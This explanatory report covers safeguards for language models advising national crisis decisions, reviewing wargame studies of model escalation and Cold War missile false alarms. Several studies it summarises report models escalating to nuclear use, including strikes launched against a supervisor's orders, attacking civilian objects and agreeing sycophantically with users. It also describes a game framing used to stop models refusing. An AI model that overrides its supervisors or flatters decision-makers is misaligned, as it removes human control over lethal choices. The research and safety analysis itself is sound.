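# Safeguards for using language models in national crisis decision-making

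## How language models enter crisis decisions and what safeguards are proposed

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language. Governments have begun to use language models to summarise intelligence, draft options and plan operations. Crisis decision-making means the choices that national leaders and their staffs make under threat of war, with little time and uncertain information. A language model becomes a model adviser when its output informs the options, assessments or recommendations that a decision-maker receives, whether or not the decision-maker knows it. As safeguards, researchers, legislators and officials have proposed banning AI in nuclear decisions, seeking advice from several different models, having people produce analysis without AI, recording and labelling AI contributions, and training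 leaders.

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) imagined an AI system with its own seat at the US National Security Council, but thought it unlikely to replace the human members. A model can shape a decision without a seat, because many people help prepare the papers that council members read, and any of them might use a model.

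### From collection to the leader

Suppose China blockades Taiwan, as in the scenario Chivvis and Kavanagh gave their workshop, and an intelligence agency intercepts a message about crews loading ammunition at a naval port.

The agency collects far more than its staff can read, so software transcribes and translates the message and sorts it among thousands of others. AI can enter the intelligence cycle here or at the analysis that follows, according to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study that Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals agency GCHQ commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute. If a model ranks the message near the bottom, an analyst may never open it.

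An analyst who opens a report compares it with other reporting and writes an assessment. A model can summarise the background, suggest explanations and produce a first draft. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) describes Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of open sources; thousands of analysts across all eighteen US intelligence agencies were using it by mid-2024. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" for the agency's analysts. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), they would draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's standards for good analysis and flag trends. Ellis said that analysts would still do the thinking. He also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Key judgments are the part of an assessment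 that busy readers are most likely to read, so drafting them is more than a clerical task.

Next a staff officer turns the assessment into a memo with options. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes how US agencies are exploring decision-support systems to speed up planning and generate alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. The Marine Corps had already built one of these tools, Hermes, with Scale AI. A model at this stage can recommend an option, or influence the choice by listing one option first and leaving another out. People tend to fix on whatever they see first, which psychologists call anchoring.

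In Washington the memo then passes through a series of committees, which the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a presidential memorandum of 20 January, sets out. Policy coordination committees, mostly of assistant secretaries, develop options. A Deputies Committee makes sure the issue has been properly analysed, a Principals Committee of cabinet members makes recommendations, and the president chairs the council itself. The council's staff must consider a full range of views and report officials' differences to the president accurately. Minutes record the principals' votes, and a formal objection can send an issue to the full council. A model could condense the agencies' papers for any of these meetings or draft the account of who disagreed, and the memorandum contains no rule about either use.

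How well the committee ladder still works is disputed. Curlee (2026) writes in *The Purge* that the council had fewer than 50 policy experts by June 2025 and that regular meetings at assistant-secretary level never resumed. Curlee was a senior council official whom the White House dismissed in April 2025, and so has a stake in the matter. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA) also describes a much smaller staff and fewer meetings, but it represents career officials and so also has a stake. If they are right, fewer specialists now review a paper that a model helped to write as it moves up the ladder, and any safeguard that relies on the committees has fewer experts and meetings to draw on.

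Most of the technical detail is lost before the assessment reaches the leader, a process Hughes and colleagues call "dimensionality reduction". The analyst may see a model's error rates and the origin of its training data. Under their scheme, those measures are reduced to two, accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single confidence rating, which helps the analyst choose a standard phrase of probability. Most of the officials they consulted thought that a finished product usually needed only a statement that AI had been used.

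### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit a vast body of writing, and developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The resulting prose is fluent whether or not it is true, so an invented date for a missile test reads as well as the real one. Engineers call such inventions hallucinations. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* warns that in wartime even a tool that only summarises could do catastrophic harm if senior officials based decisions on its summaries. The same review cites research in which several models summarised news articles about as well as people did, but good average performance is little help to a reader who cannot tell which sentence in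 a summary is wrong.

A model's output also depends on how the user phrases the question. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple, non-technical steps that users can take, and found that they substantially reduced both the models' tendency to escalate and the variation between answers. Two staff officers with the same facts and the same model can therefore bring different advice to a meeting if they phrase their questions differently. The advice also varies with the country in question. In tests for *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, models recommended escalation more readily for the United States, Britain and France than for Russia or China.

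Language models also tend to agree with the user, a weakness researchers call sycophancy. An official who asks a model why Beijing is bluffing will probably get a good list of reasons rather than a challenge to the assumption. People often rate an answer higher when it matches their beliefs, and training on those ratings can reinforce the tendency to agree. Hughes and colleagues describe such a loop in their account of confirmation bias but do not measure it.

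### The failures that safeguards target

The simplest failure is an error that nobody notices. Staff can check a summary against the originals, but Hughes and colleagues point out that manual checks can use up whatever time the model saved. Omissions are harder to catch than invented details. In the wargame behind the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI version of the National Security Council ignored specific questions.

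An error does more damage when several sources make it at once. Errors are correlated when two sources are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose an intelligence agency and a military staff each misread one message in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same message about once in a hundred. If both rely on the same model, that rate can approach one in ten, and the leader still sees two institutions in agreement. Chaining models adds to the problem because one model's mistake becomes the next one's input.

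Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. One expert in the Carnegie workshop compared an AI at the council table to having Henry Kissinger there, and Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that a human in the loop (a requirement that a person take or approve a step before it has effect) might not stop the AI from controlling the decisions. Yet participants in these exercises were mostly wary of AI. The Carnegie experts wanted to know how their hypothetical assistant worked before they would trust its recommendations. Hughes and colleagues gave 16 senior British officials fictitious AI output about a threat to an election, and the officials scrutinised it much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. However, they knew that the material came from AI and that researchers were watching, and the output came from a notional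 classification system rather than a chatbot. These exercises are therefore weak evidence of how a tired official would treat an unlabelled draft during a crisis.

Dissent can also disappear. An analyst may hesitate to challenge a system that colleagues regard as all-knowing, and a summary that combines five agencies' papers into one paragraph can hide a disagreement that no one has overruled. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the departments with the most money will probably build the best systems, and if the Pentagon has the strongest model, the Pentagon's view may carry more weight in a crisis.

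When nobody can reconstruct which judgments a model drafted or altered, a later inquiry cannot trace the model's influence. In *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a policy memo in a Stanford student journal, Solomon argues that officials may also take greater risks when they can blame an opaque system.

It is uncertain whether language models would speed up crisis decisions. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2023 that AI could help commanders decide faster. The Carnegie workshop suggested that it could instead slow decisions down, because decision-makers would have to weigh and authenticate the model's output in addition to their other work. Leaders could use any time a model saves to deliberate longer or to decide sooner, but those who believe that the adversary has automated its own decisions will feel pressure to decide sooner.

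### The proposals and their authors

In June 2024, Chivvis and Kavanagh proposed that policymakers train with the tools before a crisis and that governments, including China's, agree on norms for military AI, modeled on arms control. CSIS put more weight on the systems themselves in recommendations it wrote soon after OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for US agencies. It called for routine testing and auditing, clearer explanations from developers, and models that suit each agency's needs. It also recommended AI literacy for officials and funding for research across disciplines.

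Solomon (2026) proposes the most detailed procedure. An officer of at least lieutenant colonel's rank, or a civilian equivalent, would have to approve a model's output before anyone used it in crisis-sensitive planning, and would be legally and ethically responsible for the result. A log would record the prompt, the output and a short justification. A new oversight committee in the Pentagon would keep records for at least five years and could suspend systems that failed escalation tests. Solomon expects commanders to object to the delay. A more basic problem is that requiring approval does not correct a model's errors if the approver trusts the model too much.

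The British study, from April 2024, makes six recommendations about how intelligence reaches ministers. They include standard wording for AI-related caveats, technical detail on request, training for analysts and decision-makers, formal accreditation of systems, and a short, optional expert briefing immediately before a high-stakes meeting.

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a bipartisan Senate bill of 2023 that would have barred federal money for AI that launches nuclear weapons, or selects targets for them, without meaningful human control. The bill addressed the act of launching and left open what a model may contribute to nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform the leader and carry the orders).

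| Failure | Proposed safeguard | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected error | Routine testing and audits; accreditation of systems | CSIS; Hughes and colleagues (2024) |
| Same error repeated across sources | Comparison of several models; corroboration from reporting that people can interpret | Officials in the study by Hughes and colleagues (2024) |
| Excessive trust | Training and expert briefings | Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024); CSIS; Hughes and colleagues (2024) |
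| Lost dissent | Deliberate challenge to the preferred option | Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), as a use for AI |
| Untraceable influence | Logs of prompts, outputs and reasons; standard caveats | Solomon (2026); Hughes and colleagues (2024) |
| Compressed time | Sign-off by a named official; human control of nuclear launch | Solomon (2026); Senate bill of 2023 |

The entry on dissent leaves out a disagreement about whether red cells should use AI. A red cell is a group assigned to challenge the prevailing assessment or argue as the adversary would. Chivvis and Kavanagh, and some of the British officials, suggest that an AI system could do this work and break up groupthink. The argument for a red cell that works without AI is that if a model helped produce the consensus, a challenge from the same model may share its blind spots.

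Model diversity means using several models chosen to fail in different ways on the same question, which is different from buying models from several vendors. Ellis said that the CIA wanted several vendors because it "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its work. That policy protects the agency's supply of models, but two vendors' models may still make the same mistakes, and an agency that buys from both may never put the same question to each.

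Some of these measures change the model, through better training, testing for bias and clearer explanations of how it reaches an answer. Others change the institution that uses it, by setting who must approve an output, what staff must record, who argues the other side and which decisions are closed to AI. Accreditation combines the two, since engineers test the system and a rule bars untested ones. The two approaches depend on each other. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* suggests that the alarm about escalation may be overdone if simple steps by users reduce escalation so much, but those steps help only if staff take them under pressure, and the institution has to make sure they do. The following sections cover the institutional measures.

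### Four tests of adoption

Here, a safeguard is *proposed* if an identifiable person or body has recommended it, *adopted as policy* if a government has ordered its officials to follow it, and *binding in law* if a statute or treaty requires it. It is *shown to work* if evidence from experiments or experience indicates that it reduces the failure it targets.

The difference between policy and law has mattered in the United States. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024 (NSM-25) and its accompanying governance document set rules for national security agencies. On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with NSPM-11, which is now in force, without needing a vote in Congress. Policy can also lapse in practice without being rescinded. The order that the council's staff consider a full range of views still stands, though the meetings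 that Curlee describes may have stopped.

A safeguard's legal status does not show how well it has been tested or whether it works. There is little evidence even for a step as modest as showing analysts how uncertain a model is. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, set out to study this practice because it was unclear how analysts use the information or whether it changes how much they trust and rely on the system.

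## What simulations show about language models as crisis advisers

Most of what researchers know about language models in a crisis comes from wargames and questionnaires in which they describe an invented crisis, give a model a list of possible actions and count how often it picks the violent ones. In nearly all of these experiments, models escalated at least some of the time, but how often depended heavily on the experiment's design. In one of three 2026 studies that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. In another, it did so in at least 93% of runs under every condition.

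### Experiments from 2023 to 2025

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues published the simulation that most later work builds on or responds to. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a single model played eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation. Each day every country chose from 27 actions, and a model described the consequences for the next day. Scores for these actions ranged from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear use. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated at the start, none de-escalated over the two weeks, and the jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most, but it was the only model without further training on people's ratings, so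 its result is weak evidence about the chatbots that officials use.

The five models in Rivera's simulation are now old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that violent and nuclear actions were rare outliers in that simulation, though most of the models produced some. It also reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders, and that models with stronger reasoning did no better.

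Neither of those experiments included human players, but the National Security Institute at George Mason University's December 2023 wargame did, and the AI was more cautious than the humans. Two versions of the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, one made up of people and the other played entirely by GPT-4, managed the same crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The human committee threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 favoured high-level diplomacy and defensive steps. The institute's staff, playing China, attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu when they faced the AI committee but backed down against the human one.

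If that result is right, a restrained adviser can be dangerous. But the result comes from a single game in which Americans played China and had some exposure to the human committee's conversations. The debrief may be more useful. GPT-4 had suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication that the human committee never considered, and its members said they would probably have adopted many of them if staff or an AI assistant had raised them.

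*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison. The latest version covers 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds, in 48 teams; an earlier version had 107 people. The teams advised the president during a simulated confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia vessels. They first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of six in the same game, with 80 runs for each configuration.

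The researchers compared how often teams of human experts and simulated teams chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the humans on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were further from the experts. With only 48 human teams, the test may have missed some real differences. The models were not consistently more aggressive than the humans. All three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the humans did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically.

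The simulated discussions were poor because players made short statements and almost never disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the model to make the players argue did not help. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the actions they chose.

By 2025 researchers were also measuring how much the choice of model matters. The CSIS study of foreign policy decisions tested seven models on 400 scenarios and collected more than 66,000 question-and-answer pairs on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more often than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* examined targeting in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions. It counted attacks on civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and scored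 each strike by the civilian harm it would cause. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Average harm per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a test of one question at a time would not have shown.

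### Newer models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

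Models used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed its behavior most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the change. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a random accident built into the simulation replaced the less violent action it had chosen. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately,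 and it did so once.

The briefs encouraged boldness. They described one of the two leaders as tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A human player with the same brief might also escalate, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested language models as strategic advisers in a scenario that removed almost every practical reason for restraint. The model advises Alpha, a fictional nuclear-armed country, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which has no nuclear weapons. A launch destroys Beta, wins the game and brings no retaliation, and the prompt never mentions civilians. Nine models played three versions of the scenario in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least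 83% of runs under every condition. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched only when Alpha was losing, but it did so in 90% of those runs.

Some models behaved very differently depending on the language of the prompt. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. The Japanese reasoning often included moral concerns that were not in the prompt.

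*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and Scale AI, is the study closest to the work of a model adviser. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, and the team placed real countries in them to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models recommended an action for the named country five times per prompt, for a total of 380,560 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

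Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of these answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM. The answers also varied between runs, which an official who asked only once would not see. All five runs gave the same recommendation on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

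The models' choices depended more on which country they advised than on how the scenario was worded. They chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike changed no model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points. In the earlier CSIS study, the models were most aggressive on behalf of the United States and Britain. The two studies used different models and measures, so they do not contradict each other, but they give little support to the idea that models have one fixed national bias. Some of the variation may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

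Restraint in crises also did not carry over to arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis and never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use to a named country in Jensen's benchmark, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games as a national leader in Payne's study, and launched almost every time in Touchent's contest. Because the experiments differed in the model's role, the available actions and what counted as winning, a rate from any one of them is a poor guide to what the same model would write in an options memo.

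### The user-intervention experiment

If small changes in a prompt can make a model more aggressive, others might make it calmer. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* tested this in 2025 with a simplified copy of Rivera's game. The copy kept the eight countries, the 14 days and the scoring, but used only the neutral opening and one model, Mistral-7B. This small model has had little safety training, so the two researchers expected it to be hard to restrain. They ran ten simulations under each condition.

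They first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the most probable one, so its answers vary less.

The researchers then returned to the original temperature and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. One version added ChatGPT's short summary of a RAND review of research on escalation as context. Another told the model to write private notes, before acting, on how to pursue its objectives while reducing the chance of an unwanted response. A third asked for private notes on de-escalation strategies.

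| Condition | Average escalation score per country | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Context about escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Notes on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Telling the model what to think about reduced escalation far more than giving it background knowledge, which had little effect. The de-escalation notes and the lowest temperature each cut violent actions by more than 80%. No nuclear actions occurred with the de-escalation notes, though the baseline games had only about six in total. Some escalation remained under every condition. On the last day, the average score was 6.5 with the de-escalation notes, compared with 11.1 at baseline.

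The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model in one scenario is limited evidence for that conclusion, as the paper partly acknowledges in its limitations section. The game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a country that gave in to every demand would score very well. In the George Mason game, China attacked the cautious committee.

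Extra instructions do not always make a model less aggressive. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when it was given the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Longer simulated discussion also led all three of their models to choose more aggressive actions. In a scenario where Alpha was already winning, Touchent found that telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. When the instruction asked for the analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37%. It seems that asking a model to think before it answers can make it more or less aggressive, depending on what the instruction leads it to think about.

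Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but if its most probable answer is bad, staff will get that answer nearly every time. Jensen and colleagues ran all their prompts at a temperature of 1, so a lower setting would probably have raised agreement between runs. But the most consistent model in their escalation scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

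### Limits of the evidence

In the experiments by Rivera, Payne and Drinkall (*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*), the model was in command and its choices took effect, whereas a person can question, rewrite or ignore advice from a model. Models were asked for advice in Jensen's benchmark and Touchent's vignettes, but nobody received it, so these studies cannot show whether a recommendation would have changed a leader's decision. That depends on how people use AI advice, which researchers have studied in other experiments.

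The answer format matters too, because staff rarely ask a model to choose one of five letters. In a small check, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options and propose something else, which the models did in 19% of the escalation answers and 39% of the others. All 14 responses that rejected the arms-control options proposed cooperation with conditions attached. Most of the alternatives resembled a listed option with something added, such as a fallback held in reserve, but such additions are much of what diplomats argue about. The benchmark also had no option to consult allies or ask for more information.

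All the crises were invented, and some were deliberately unlike real ones. When Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. This stopped the refusals, but it also showed that a model can treat the same choice differently when it is presented as a game. Government systems may also behave differently because they have their own instructions, documents and tools.

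It is also unclear what the models should be compared with. Lamparth's study reports that models can be more aggressive than experts, with no significant difference on about half of the actions, though Payne cites it as showing that models were significantly more aggressive. In the George Mason game, the humans were more aggressive than the models. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts disagree so sharply that a fair baseline would need a wide range of them.

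There is little history against which to judge the models' behavior. The models in Payne's games look reckless because no leader has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers. But Payne points out that this record covers only 80 years, and that the taboo on nuclear use may be weaker than it seems because no crisis has yet tested it enough. Even if the models behaved exactly like human players, that would not show whether their advice was good, since people in wargames also make mistakes and know that nobody will die.

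### Safeguards the results bear on

The evidence is most relevant to testing before use. Solomon's proposal would let a Pentagon committee suspend systems that fail escalation tests, but a model could pass in English with no deadline and fail in another language or with an hour left to decide. A useful test would use the system as the agency has set it up, repeat each question, shuffle the order of the options, and vary the country, language and time pressure.

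Staff could also ask a model the same question several times during a crisis, since this takes little time or effort. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, staff could report that in their memo, and the reader would learn more than from either answer alone. None of these studies tested whether leaders would make good use of such a figure. Standard prompts could reduce the variation between offices, though a prompt that always asks for de-escalation would build a policy preference into what looks like neutral staff work.

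The results suggest that logs should record more than the user's question and the model's answer. A later inquiry would also need the hidden instructions, the temperature, the model's version and the language in which it reasoned, because a change in any of these might have produced different advice.

In Jensen's escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their pattern of answers, which gives some support for consulting several models. These benchmarks have no correct answers, so they cannot show whether different models also make different mistakes. Using a single model to simulate several advisers looks like a poor substitute, given how readily Lamparth's simulated players agreed, although that result comes from models that are now old.

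A ban on AI in launch decisions would cover only part of what the models recommended. The 2023 Senate bill concerned launching and targeting nuclear weapons, but the models in Jensen's benchmark rarely recommended using nuclear weapons and often recommended threatening to use them. A proposed threat can reach the president as one line in an options memo, well before anyone makes a decision the ban would cover.

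## Procedures adopted after the Cold War false alarms

The history of the US missile warning system gives some evidence of how officials treat a machine's mistake when they think the danger is real, which wargames cannot show. Between October 1979 and June 1980, the system's radars and computers repeatedly gave officers false indications of a Soviet attack, and the officers had minutes to decide whether to believe them. None of these alarms involved a language model, but declassified memos and two official inquiries document what the officers saw, how they found the errors and what the government changed.

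### From the sensors to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes how satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. Because the two methods rely on different physics, something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other.

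Sensor data went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's results with the data from those sensors.

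An intercontinental missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning of such a launch, but a 1960s radar system gave only three to seven minutes of warning of missiles fired from submarines near the coast. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official, said the president would have three to seven minutes to decide.

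When a detection looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts held a telephone conference. These conferences had three levels, each bringing in more senior people.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | Decide whether a detection was a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
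| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Determine the nature of the threat and start protecting forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Respond to a threat that persisted | 0 |

One of the four threat assessment conferences took place at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. Odom (1979) described it in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* to his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to start another call, which would have included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, Harold Brown. The officer considered doing so but decided against it, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time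 of impact was passing. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom wrote that he could have connected the president instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

### Test data on the live system, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software for its new computer system when a simulated Soviet attack entered the live warning system. NORAD's screens showed a mass raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, and the system automatically sent the warning to the other command posts. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the alert procedures for a real one. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference.

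In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) advised Brzezinski to pass Brown's written explanation on to the president. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the data coming directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's picture. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found no missiles. Brown told President Carter that the conference had taken less than six minutes from the first alarm to rule out an attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured from when the test data appeared.

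By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Global Issues, 2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records.

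A better-known story about that day is also doubtful. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter, in this account, when a third call cancelled the warning. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and he may have mixed up two events, because the hour and the numbers resemble the alarm on 3 June 1980 at least as closely as the one that day.

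After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure, and his staff could not reproduce it. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money.

Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), software at a new radar site mistook a simulated missile for a real one on 5 March, and the next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. Before the second test, the organisers had given everyone concerned 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights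 at NORAD and opened a voice line to all users, so staff recognised the error immediately.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At 2.26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the number soon jumped to 200. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape a real attack.

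The display cleared, but six minutes after the first false report it showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, then 220 intercontinental missiles, all supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post had concluded within minutes that the data was false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the alert lasted more than half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically set off protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

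A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was in the equipment that assembled the messages, and when it failed, some of the zeros randomly became twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending. A similar error had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, and NORAD had begun to investigate it.

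After the alarm on 3 June, technicians changed the software to catch a repeat. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. The new software failed to stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD rejected the warning at once, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists the event as a fifth threat assessment conference. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written on the day of the event, places it below that level.

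### The corrections

The changes below come from the Senate and GAO inquiries and from Pentagon documents.

| Fault | Correction |
|---|---|
| Test data could reach the live system | A separate test centre in Colorado Springs, at a cost of $16 million |
| Line checks looked like attack warnings | A new format without missile numbers, and an alarm at NORAD whenever a real warning went out |
| NORAD did not check outgoing messages against its own data | Software that traced each message, and error-checking codes |
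| NORAD could not see what it sent | A display of outgoing messages, with NORAD's commander releasing every warning |
| SAC alerted its bombers at any indication of attack | An instruction, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' first |
| Command posts had to contact one another during an alarm | Voice lines that stayed open all the time |
| Forces might respond before anyone had confirmed an attack | A ruling by NORAD's commander that the country was under attack before anything beyond basic precautions |

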